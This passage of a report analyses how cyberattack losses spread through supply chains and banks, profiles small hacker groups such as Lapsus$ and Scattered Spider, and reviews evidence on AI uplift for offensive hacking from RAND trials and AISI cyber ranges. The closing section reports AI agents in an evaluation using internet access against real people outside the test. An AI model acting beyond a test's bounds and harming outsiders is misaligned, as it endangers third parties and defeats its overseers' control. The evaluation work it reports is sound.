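Crosignani and colleagues also measured what happened to firms that NotPetya never infected. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for firms that the malware had hit directly. After leaving out Ukrainian and Russian firms and organisations without public accounts, they had the eight companies in the table. They then used a commercial database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight.

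The next step was to compare each customer with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that did not trade with any of the eight. Suppose two American companies make medical equipment, and one ships it with Maersk while the other uses a rival that was not infected. If the profits of Maersk's customer fall by more after June 2017, the extra fall is an estimate of what the attack cost it. The comparison is fairly convincing because NotPetya reached the eight companies through Ukrainian tax software, which had nothing to do with how well their customers were run, and because the profits of the two groups had followed similar trends before the attack.

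The customers' annual operating profit fell by an extra 1.3% of their assets, or $13 million for a firm with $1 billion in assets. A typical firm in the sample earned about 5% of its assets a year, so the drop was around a quarter of its profit. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, about four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported.

This estimate, which they call conservative, is imprecise. The 1.3% figure has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so a conventional 95% range runs from about 0.1% to 2.5%. Scaling the total in proportion, the customers' loss could be from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. Customers fairly clearly lost money, but it is much less certain that they lost four times as much as the direct victims.

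The loss fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit lost profit equal to 2.9% of their assets, while those with five or more showed no loss. Customers also did worse if the missing product was specialised, as measured by how much its maker spent on research. On this evidence, the losses were large but spread only to direct customers, since neither the suppliers of the companies that were hit nor the customers' own customers suffered a significant loss.

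The losses probably stopped there partly because the customers could borrow. They used up spare cash and took on more long-term debt. In the United States, they also drew more on credit lines their banks had already agreed to provide. Banks charged them higher interest because they looked riskier, but the customers were no more likely than similar firms to miss payments. They did not significantly cut jobs or investment either.

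This was easier than it might otherwise have been because the economy was growing in 2017 and most firms in the database were large and listed on a stock exchange. A small trucking company at the New Jersey port would not appear in the data, and it may not have had a credit line.

Within six months, customers had also started 13% to 15% more relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms had, and in 2018 they became more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them. These changes may have made them less vulnerable to the next stoppage.

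### A model of losses between industries

Economists often estimate how a loss spreads through an economy with an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others. Welburn and Strong extended this method to cyberattacks. They used it to estimate the total loss from an incident at a single firm, and compared its results with a case in which the damage was known. In its basic form the model is one equation:

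$$x = Ax + f$$

Here *x* is a list of what each industry produces, and *f* is final demand, meaning what households, governments and foreign buyers purchase. *A* is a table of recipes. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of industry *i*'s product that industry *j* uses to make one unit of its own. *Ax* is therefore everything that industries sell to one another, and the equation states that total output equals those sales plus final demand. Solving it for *x* gives:

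$$x = (I - A)^{-1} f = f + Af + A^2 f + \dots$$

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The sum on the right counts the goods that final buyers want, then the inputs needed to make those goods, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

Take an economy with two sectors and these invented recipes:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (I - A)^{-1} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 1.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.267 & 1.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

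To make one unit, sector 1 uses 0.1 units of its own product and 0.2 units of sector 2's. If an attack costs sector 1 ten units of final demand, the losses build up as follows:

| Output lost | Sector 1 | Sector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to final buyers | 10 | 0 |
| Inputs no longer needed for those sales | 1 | 2 |
| Inputs no longer needed for those inputs | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| All later rounds | 0.3 | 0.3 |
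| Total | 12 | 2.7 |

Output falls by 14.7 units in total, but income falls by only 10. The output figure counts some products twice, once when one sector sells them to the other and again as part of the finished goods. After paying for its inputs, sector 1 keeps 0.7 of each unit it sells as wages and profit, so its 12-unit fall in output reduces income by 8.4. Sector 2 keeps 0.6, so its 2.7-unit fall reduces income by 1.6. The basic model shows who bears a loss but does not increase the total loss of income, so its ratio of 14.7 to 10 is not comparable with the fourfold figure for NotPetya.

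In this version of the model, losses travel from a firm to its suppliers, because a firm that sells less also orders less. NotPetya's losses mainly travelled the other way, to the customers of firms that could not deliver. Modelling those losses requires a further assumption about how much a customer can produce without the missing input.

The recipes in *A* are also fixed, which leaves out several ways of avoiding a loss. A customer may be able to buy from someone else, as the customers with five or more suppliers probably did. A factory with two weeks of parts in stock can keep running through a one-week stoppage in supply. Some sales are only delayed, such as the €35 million that Beiersdorf moved from the second quarter of 2017 to the third. The model therefore tends to overstate the cost of a short interruption. It may understate the cost of a long one, because it doesn't allow for suppliers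 going bankrupt or for the lack of a cheap part stopping a whole production line.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025 hit suppliers hard. JLR shut down its computer systems and stopped production worldwide, including at its British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, JLR's British factories were idle for five weeks from 1 September. Suppliers had orders delayed or cancelled and didn't know when new ones would come. Dealers also lost access to some systems at times.

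The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit group that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations and thought the attack was the country's most economically damaging cyber event so far. Most of the cost came from lost production at JLR and its suppliers.

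JLR bore over half of the cost, which leaves less than £950 million for the other organisations, or under £190,000 each on average. An individual company's loss could be far from this average, since a company that makes a single part for JLR had far more to lose than one with many customers. In NotPetya, by contrast, the estimated losses of customers were several times those of the direct victims. However, the NotPetya estimate measures a fall in profits, while the JLR estimate measures a wider economic cost in one country.

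The £1.9 billion is a modelled estimate that the Cyber Monitoring Centre published in October 2025, before JLR had fully recovered. The Centre warned that the figure depended heavily on when full production would resume. BriefTea's *Jaguar Land Rover supplier fears job cuts will devastate West Midlands*, a summary of a Guardian article from September 2026, puts the cost to JLR at £200 million, probably because that figure leaves out lost production. JLR has since announced 4,000 job cuts, but it attributes them to competition, so they are not clear evidence of lasting harm from the attack.

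Credit helped to contain the losses, as it did after NotPetya, but this time it had government backing. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reported a government guarantee for a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers. Many small suppliers depend mainly on one customer and have little cash, so they would find it harder to wait out a stoppage than the large firms in the NotPetya study.

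Nobody has publicly established who attacked JLR. A loose group of hackers, some of them in Britain, claimed credit at first. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), a New York Times story, reported that investigators now believed Russians were behind the attack. A Greek copy of the story on hashmag.gr (2026) adds that nobody had demanded money and that five people familiar with an investigation blamed Russian hackers. Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, reports that experts suspected hackers backed by the Kremlin, partly because of the timing and the unfamiliar ransomware. The British government had not named a culprit by late October 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). The case is good evidence of how far the effects of one firm's stoppage can spread, but because the attackers may have had state backing, it is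 poor evidence of what a small independent group can do.

### When a large bank cannot send payments

Firms that NotPetya harmed indirectly were able to borrow because their banks were working normally. An attack on a large bank could leave other firms short of money just when they need to borrow it.

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) studied this risk using records of payments made in 2018 through Fedwire, a system run by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Banks use Fedwire to send each other large sums from their *reserves*, the money they hold in accounts at the Federal Reserve. It carried about $2.85 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent close to half of all payments by value, and the top ten sent over 60%.

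The researchers took each day in turn and supposed that one of the five busiest banks could receive payments but not send any. Money would then pile up at that bank while others waited for it. They assumed that every other bank would pay as it really had that day, and recalculated how much each would have left in the evening. A bank counted as *impaired* if its reserves *r* fell unusually low by its own recent standards:

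$$r < \bar{r} - 2\sigma$$

Here *r̄* is the bank's average over the previous 30 days, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much its reserves normally vary.

On average, 6% of the other banks became impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The percentages differ so much because large banks mostly pay one another. In the later journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average share of the network impaired at 31%, which is the better figure to use.

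In this study, an impaired bank is one that is short of cash compared with a normal evening. It may still have plenty of money and has not necessarily failed. The result also depends on the other banks paying as usual. If they knew which bank was in trouble, they could stop paying it and keep more cash.

Banks might also hold back payments to everyone. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated this and found that it raised the share of impaired banks only slightly, but the value of missing payments could exceed two and a half times daily GDP. The country would not necessarily lose that much output, because Fedwire normally carries dozens of times daily GDP as the same money changes hands repeatedly, and a late payment can still arrive the next day. The harm would depend on who needed the money that day, for example to pay wages.

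The disruption could also start outside the largest banks. If a technology company serving several large and medium-sized banks failed, all its clients would have trouble at the same time, and banks holding an average of 60% of assets would become impaired.

### Cyber runs

In an ordinary bank run, customers withdraw their money because they fear the bank cannot repay everyone. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) describes a run in which customers fear losing access to their accounts. A large company that must pay suppliers tomorrow may move its deposits today even if it thinks the bank is solvent.

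Such a run could spread to healthy banks. News of an attack on one bank makes an attack on another seem more likely, so customers of the second bank may withdraw as a precaution. Others may then withdraw because they expect a rush, which gives the remaining customers more reason to do the same. Withdrawals spread in a similar way in 2008, after one money market fund lost money on the bankrupt bank Lehman Brothers. Most of the withdrawals that followed came from funds with no significant exposure to Lehman.

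Duffie and Younger also mention that in June 2014, depositors rushed to withdraw money from Bulgaria's largest domestic bank after fake emails warned that it was short of cash. Another Bulgarian bank was already in trouble, so the emails were not the only cause.

A real attack might not set off a run at the bank it hit. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a bank with broken payment systems may be unable to pay anyone, in which case customers gain nothing by being first in the queue. Customers might still withdraw from the parts of the bank that worked, or from other banks.

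Duffie and Younger examined how well 12 large US banks could cope with a run by companies and other institutions, which had more than $2.8 trillion on deposit there. The banks held enough cash and quickly sellable assets to cover 78% of those deposits, so they could meet withdrawals in a severe run in which 75% left within 30 days. The custody banks among them, which look after securities for other investors, could cover closer to 50% and would need to borrow in a run that severe. Duffie and Younger stress that their withdrawal rates are highly conjectural, because it is hard to model how urgently depositors would want to leave, which depends partly on what they expect others to do.

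### What central banks can do

A central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. This is a strong reason to worry less about a bank run set off by a cyberattack, because the Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as it needs to lend. Authorities can also relax the rules on how much cash banks must hold, delay payments or declare a bank holiday to give engineers time for repairs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged banks' communications in Manhattan, the Federal Reserve lent heavily and payments recovered within days.

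A longer outage would require much more lending. In simulations by Eisenbach and colleagues, the average shortage of cash grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth, about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. The Federal Reserve could lend that much, but a loan does not repair a bank's computers or restore its records of what each customer owns. Meanwhile, a firm that is waiting for money may be unable to make its own payments.

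Duffie and Younger worry more about slow payments than about banks running out of cash. If nobody knew how far an attack had spread, firms might hesitate to send money through any of the usual banks. They could move it into money market funds, but these are outside the payment system and could not handle everyday payments on that scale. Duffie and Younger therefore suggest an "emergency payment node", a simple bank that would open only in a crisis to process payments between the most important nonbank financial firms.

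Banks also need account records they can trust before they can safely pay anyone. The US financial industry has set up a scheme called Sheltered Harbor to protect those records, and in 2019 it covered about 70% of deposit accounts.

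## What individuals and small groups have done, and what held them back

Individuals or small groups carried out several of the best-known cyberattacks, usually without intending to cause as much harm as they did. The table compares the perpetrators as far as the public record allows. It leaves out the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 and on supermarket refrigeration in 2026 because the attackers and their aims are unknown.

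| Event | People | Skill and resources | State support | Aim | Was the scale intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | One student | Expert programming, little money | None | To show that security was weak | No |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | One student | Modest programming, little money | None | Passwords for internet access | No |
| Dyn, 2016 | A group that included a minor | Published code and hijacked devices | None known | To knock a gaming network offline | Apparently not |
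| WannaCry, 2017 | Three people charged | Leaked exploit | North Korea | Ransom, perhaps disruption | Unclear |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Four accused developers and others | High skill, months of preparation | Russia | To harm Ukraine | Disputed |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unknown | High skill, many months | Russia | Espionage | Wide access yes, disruption no |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminal gang | Ordinary ransomware skills | None known | Ransom | No |
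| Kaseya, 2021 | Criminal gang | A zero-day | None known | Ransom | Many victims yes, closed shops no |
| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | Loose group with teenage members | Deception, little money | None known | Notoriety and extortion | Partly |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Unknown | Over two years of skilled work | Unknown | Hidden access to computers | Probably, but it failed |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Criminal gang | A zero-day | None known | Extortion | Yes |
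| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminal gang and a partner | Stolen login details | None known | Ransom | Unclear |
| Transport for London, 2024 | Two convicted, others unknown | Considerable hacking skill | None known | Mainly bravado | No |
| British retailers, 2025 | Unknown, four arrested | Impersonation and ransomware | None known | Extortion | Unclear |

The individuals who acted alone, Morris and de Guzman, lost control of what they released. The gangs that deliberately reached many victims wanted money from them. In none of these cases did a group without state support set out to cause widespread, lasting disruption and succeed. These are famous events, so they don't show how many people tried something similar and failed.

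### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large technology companies in 2021 and 2022 and boasted about it on the messaging app Telegram. Their victims included Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2023 that the group relied mostly on cheap, well-known methods. Members tricked employees into giving them access or paid insiders for it, so they rarely needed to exploit a new software flaw.

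The best-documented member is Arion Kurtaj, who was 17 when he broke into Uber, the financial company Revolut and the game developer Rockstar in September 2022. He was on bail for earlier offences and living in a hotel because rival hackers had threatened him. Police had taken his computer, but Martin (2026) reports in *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years* that he used a streaming stick plugged into the hotel television instead.

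Kurtaj stole 90 clips of an unreleased game from Rockstar, published them and threatened to release its source code. Prosecutors put the cost of the Uber attack alone at more than $2.8 million, according to Xinhua's *GTA 6 hacker gets seven-year jail term* (2026). The leak did not visibly hurt the game, which had estimated sales of $3.79 billion on its first day in November 2026.

A court placed Kurtaj under a hospital order in December 2023 because psychiatrists considered him unfit to stand trial. A new assessment in 2025 found him fit, and he pleaded guilty in November 2026. The judge sentenced him to seven years on 23 November, but he left court the same day because of the time he had already spent in custody.

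### Scattered Spider

Scattered Spider is a similar English-speaking network with no fixed membership. Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, describes members who posed as employees or contractors so that IT help desks would let them in. A campaign of fake text messages in summer 2022 led to intrusions and data thefts at more than 130 organisations, according to Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*. A ransomware attack in September 2023 disrupted MGM Resorts' Las Vegas casinos for days and cost the company an estimated $100 million.

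US courts have sentenced all five people whom prosecutors charged in November 2024. Noah Urban received ten years, Tyler Buchanan six years, Ahmed Elbadawy and Evans Osiebo 45 months each, and Joel Evans two years (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). Buchanan, a Scot, was sentenced last, on 17 November 2026. He took part in a scheme that stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals.

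The main British case is the intrusion into Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport. Between 31 August and 3 September 2024, Owen Flowers, 17, and Thalha Jubair, 18, worked with others to get deeper into TfL's network. Flowers broadcast their progress to a small audience of fellow enthusiasts. TfL ended the intrusion by disconnecting its systems from the internet.

Trains and buses kept running, but the attack on Transport for London (TfL) disrupted the supply of concessionary travel cards and the booking service for Dial-a-Ride, which carries vulnerable Londoners. The National Crime Agency, which investigated, says that 148 systems stopped working, all 27,000 employees had to visit an office to reset their passwords, and the attack cost TfL £29 million.

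The agency also said that shutting down the transport network could have cost the British economy up to £56 billion, nearly 2,000 times as much. In *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the sentencing judge called that figure highly speculative because it rested on consequences that "neither occurred nor were intended". The judge found that the two had acted recklessly, mainly out of "selfish bravado". Both pleaded guilty on the day their trial was due to start, and on 16 July 2026 each received five and a half years.

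In spring 2025 intruders attacked three British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S), the Co-op and Harrods. M&S stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed some on 10 June. These dates fit the seven-week suspension of online clothing orders reported in Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026), though Armstrong (2026), in *M&S to face shareholder grilling over cyber attack recovery*, reports that the website was down for 12 weeks. M&S also suspended bonuses for all 63,000 staff.

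M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports £131.3 million in costs related to the attack and £100 million received from insurers. The costs do not include lost sales, which are reflected in adjusted profit. That fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. Adjusted profit excludes the incident costs but includes the insurance money, without which it would have fallen by about £310 million. The attack may not explain the whole drop.

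The Co-op limited the damage by restricting its own systems. Co-op (2026) estimates that doing so cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit.

In July 2025 police arrested four people aged 17 to 20, including Flowers and Jubair, over the attacks on the retailers. A year later, The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years* reported that prosecutors had not charged anyone over the attacks, so no court has established who was responsible. Flowers and Jubair were convicted of offences involving TfL, and Flowers was also convicted of offences involving two American hospital groups.

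The retail attacks cost much more than the one on TfL, but large companies could still survive the losses. Shoppers found some empty shelves but could usually buy food elsewhere.

### How criminals buy the skills they lack

Someone who is good at deceiving a help desk doesn't need to know how to write ransomware or launder money, because other criminals sell these services. *Access brokers* break into organisations and sell the way in, without necessarily knowing what the buyer plans to do. Ransomware operators write the malicious software, run the websites where victims negotiate, and rent both to *affiliates*, who carry out the attacks and usually keep most of the ransom. Launderers take a cut for turning cryptocurrency into money that the attackers can spend without revealing its source.

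Other services are more specialised. According to Krebs, US prosecutors allege that Jubair helped run a Telegram channel that sold a way to divert a victim's calls and text messages, including the one-time codes that many companies use to check logins.

This market makes it hard to say how many people are behind an attack. Two affiliates may carry out an intrusion themselves but depend on dozens of people they have never met. Internal chats leaked from the Conti ransomware gang in 2022 showed that it had salaried staff, managers and recruiters. A small group can therefore do more than its members' skills would allow, but only while its suppliers stay in business.

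Ransomware suppliers are not very reliable. After UnitedHealth paid the ransom for Change Healthcare, the affiliate behind the attack complained that Blackcat's operators had kept all of it. In 2024 an international police operation took over the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware services. Investigators found that up to 114 of its 194 affiliates had paid to join but had apparently never received a ransom.

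The market also mainly supplies what its customers can make money from. Many criminals will pay for access to a company that can afford a ransom, but far fewer have a reason to pay for an engineer's knowledge of a particular power station. A group that wanted to cause lasting physical damage would probably have to find that knowledge itself.

### Limits on the capacity to cause harm

The need for skilled labour limits extortion less than it used to, because attackers can rent tools they cannot write themselves. It still strongly limits long operations, such as the one against XZ Utils, and attacks on unusual equipment. People with the right skills can also earn a good living legally, which makes them expensive to recruit.

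Breaking into a single large company is not very hard either, as the 130 organisations breached in 2022 show. It is much harder to get access that extends to many other organisations. Flowers and Jubair got into TfL, but London's other employers did not use TfL's computers, so the two could affect them only by stopping the trains.

Intruders also need time to work unnoticed. They have to learn how a network is arranged and find the systems that matter, and each step may give them away. TfL's attackers had four days. The security company Mandiant found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024, compared with 416 days in 2011. Part of that fall reflects the growth of ransomware, whose operators reveal themselves when they demand payment, so defenders have improved less at finding hidden intruders than the fall suggests. Still, a group that needs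 months of preparation runs a high risk of discovery.

Attackers who cannot control how an attack spreads, as with the Morris worm, have difficulty achieving a specific result, but this does not limit the damage the attack can do.

Money matters less for a first intrusion than for sustaining an operation. Kurtaj needed almost none, but a group that attacks several targets over years has to support its members and pay for services. Extortion can provide this money. Jubair's US indictment, which covers 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, alleges that Scattered Spider's victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. The charges remain unproven. Spending the money exposes criminals to the police, who can trace many cryptocurrency payments. The US government recovered about half of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid.

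Arrests limit what a group can do by taking skilled people out of action. The National Crime Agency says its action against Flowers and Jubair effectively halted Scattered Spider, and that Microsoft agreed the arrests had weakened the group. The agency is judging its own success, and it warns that other criminals may keep using the name. Arrest without detention did much less to stop Flowers. He was already on bail for ransomware attacks on US companies when police first arrested him over TfL on 6 September 2024, and they caught him in the middle of an attack on the American hospital groups.

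### Limits on the wish to cause harm

Most criminals who attack companies want payment, and a general collapse would prevent it, because victims need working banks to pay a ransom and criminals need somewhere to spend it. After the Colonial shutdown, DarkSide publicly said it wanted to make money, not to cause problems for society. By then it had an interest in looking harmless, but the statement also made commercial sense because the fuel shortage had drawn unwelcome attention from the US government.

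The desire for payment makes gangs unlikely to cause a catastrophe deliberately, but it does little to stop them from causing one by accident. No single gang expects its next attack to bring down the economy, so each has a reason to go ahead even if all of them would lose from a collapse.

It also does not apply to people who want attention. CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*, a statement from the British prosecutors, reports that Flowers threatened to lock the American hospital groups' systems while acknowledging in a chat that this might kill an elderly patient on life support. Extremists and people with a personal grievance may care even less about consequences. They have not yet caused a cyberattack on the scale of NotPetya, but that could be because few have the skills or because they prefer other methods.

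Fear of arrest had little visible effect on the young men in the British cases. Kurtaj and Flowers both offended while on bail, and Jubair attacked TfL while serving an 18-month youth rehabilitation order. Police had visited Flowers in October 2023 about hoax emergency calls and offered to help him use his skills legally, but he declined. These cases do not show how many other teenagers police visits deterred, because those teenagers never appear in court. Gangs in Russia face little risk of arrest while they stay there, because Russia does not extradite its citizens, and many avoid Russian victims to keep that risk low.

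### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If lack of motive and fear of arrest restrain most people but not everyone, the risk depends largely on how much harm the exceptions can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but Bostrom thinks this may be due more to luck than to caution.

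Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, so few governments and no private individuals have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make one at home from common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people would, and police could not stop them all. He calls such people the "apocalyptic residual".

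A simple formula shows why a few are enough. Suppose that *n* people are able to cause a catastrophe, a share *w* of them is willing to try, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - ws)^n$$

In an invented example, if a million people are capable, one in a million of them is willing and the chance of success is 10%, *P* is about 10%. If ten million people are capable and the other figures stay the same, *P* rises to 63%. Making a dangerous technology easier to use can therefore raise the risk even when hardly anyone wants to misuse it.

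Bostrom considers the hypothesis plausible enough to take seriously but does not claim that it is true. He also sets a high threshold for "civilizational devastation", which he defines as at least 15% of the world's population dying or world output falling by more than half for over ten years.

Cyberattacks fit part of this argument. Software costs almost nothing to copy, a teenager can break into a large company, and some attackers care very little about the consequences. But even NotPetya's damage, usually estimated at $10 billion, was only about one part in 8,000 of world output in 2017.

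They fit the rest less well because people can repair software and restore services. A bomb destroys a city for good, whereas Maersk reinstalled its computers in ten days. Using a vulnerability also tends to reveal it, so each attack gives other organisations a chance to patch. To halve world output for a decade, attackers would have to keep causing new failures faster than people could repair the old ones. If they cause *a* major outages a year and each lasts *T* years, the average number under way at once is:

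$$L = aT$$

If there were a hundred outages a year and each lasted ten days, about three would be under way at any one time. If each lasted two months, as the one at Change Healthcare did, about 17 would be. That would be very costly but far from enough to halve the world's output, unless each outage stopped a large part of the economy.

This reply depends on *T* staying short, which it might not in a very large event. Organisations would compete for the same repair specialists and spare equipment, so each additional outage could lengthen the others. Some repairs also come late, and NotPetya infected machines that nobody had patched after WannaCry. Even a short outage can cause permanent harm if a patient dies while a hospital's systems are down.

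So far, cyberattacks have been closer to a recurring source of serious damage than to one of Bostrom's black balls, and this affects the remedy. For easy nukes, Bostrom considers preventive policing so thorough that it could require constant surveillance of everyone, because even one successful attack would be unacceptable. For cyberattacks, faster patches and tested backups can lower both *s* and *T* without anyone identifying the attacker in advance.

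## Whether AI lets less skilled attackers do more

Bostrom's argument depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe. AI could raise that number by doing work that used to require years of training. *Uplift* is researchers' term for how much better a person can do a task with AI than without it.

The evidence about uplift is mostly about what AI systems can do in tests and how criminals and spies use them. Very little of it is about damage that would not have happened without AI.

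### A trial with people and chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026 to test whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the trial. RAND recruited 157 participants, from novices to people with a technical background, and asked them to break into practice systems. Half could ask AI models for help, and the other half worked without it. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available when the trial began.

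The participants faced three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of the gains were not statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly have produced them even if AI made no difference. However, a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 novices had AI and 48% of them finished, while 40 had no AI and 30% finished. The difference is 18 points, but its standard error is:

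$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{40} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40}} \approx 0.11$$

A 95% range would then run from about −3 to 39 points, which includes both no benefit and a very large one. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI was useless to novices, even in 2025.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

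### The same challenges with AI agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, and newer work by its own researchers superseded it four weeks later. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to an *AI agent*, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with models that anyone could buy in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

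Since the trial, the models had improved and had begun to do the work themselves. Participants using a chatbot had to understand its advice, carry it out and work out what went wrong if it failed, whereas an agent runs the commands, reads the results and tries again. RAND changed both the models and how they were used at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Better models make a large difference in a long attack because every step has to work. If an attack has *m* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is:

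$$P = p^m$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of 32-step attacks. At 99%, it finishes 72%. Models can therefore fail to complete attacks for years, then start completing them after a modest improvement in accuracy per step.

No novices took part in the retest, so it did not measure uplift directly. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who could install the agent could have got the same results. This is reasonable because the instructions were so simple, although a novice might not notice when the agent was wrong. The comparison is also slightly flawed because one model used progress that another had left on a practice system. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning that a badly cleaned-up break-in could help the next intruder.

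The trial now mainly shows how much chatbots helped people in 2025, and is no longer good evidence of how much AI can help a novice.

### What a practice network leaves out

RAND's practice systems had flaws for the agent to find and nobody defending them, so failed attempts cost it almost nothing. Suppose that an agent may try each step up to *k* times. Its chance of finishing becomes:

$$P = \left(1 - (1 - p)^k\right)^m$$

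If an attack has 32 steps and each try at a step has a 70% chance of working (an invented figure), an agent that gets one try per step finishes about once in 90,000 attacks. With up to five tries per step, it finishes 93% of them. If a security team also has a 5% chance of noticing each try and shuts the intruder out as soon as it does, the agent's chance of finishing falls to about 9%.

A test without defenders can greatly exaggerate an AI agent's chances against a well-guarded organisation. It better predicts the agent's chances against small firms, many of which have nobody watching their networks at night. Even against these firms, a real attacker has to find a way in, and there may not be one.

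Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but such tests cost much more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which tests without defenders don't measure.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI tests AI agents on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In its first two ranges, the agent started with access to the network and faced no defenders. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete one range, The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

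| Range | What it simulates | Complete attacks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 in a newer version; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An attack that involves industrial controls | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a company with stronger security | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

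In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of individual expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the newer rate, task length grows 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend.

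The newest result is from 1 December 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), both models found their own routes without human help, and the range's builders had not planted one for them to find. This answers one objection to the earlier ranges, that they were built around attacks their designers knew would work.

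GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be very high for a complete attack.

Another objection is that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do the same work. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

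More realistic tests can also be dangerous. In an evaluation in summer 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it against real people outside the test. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

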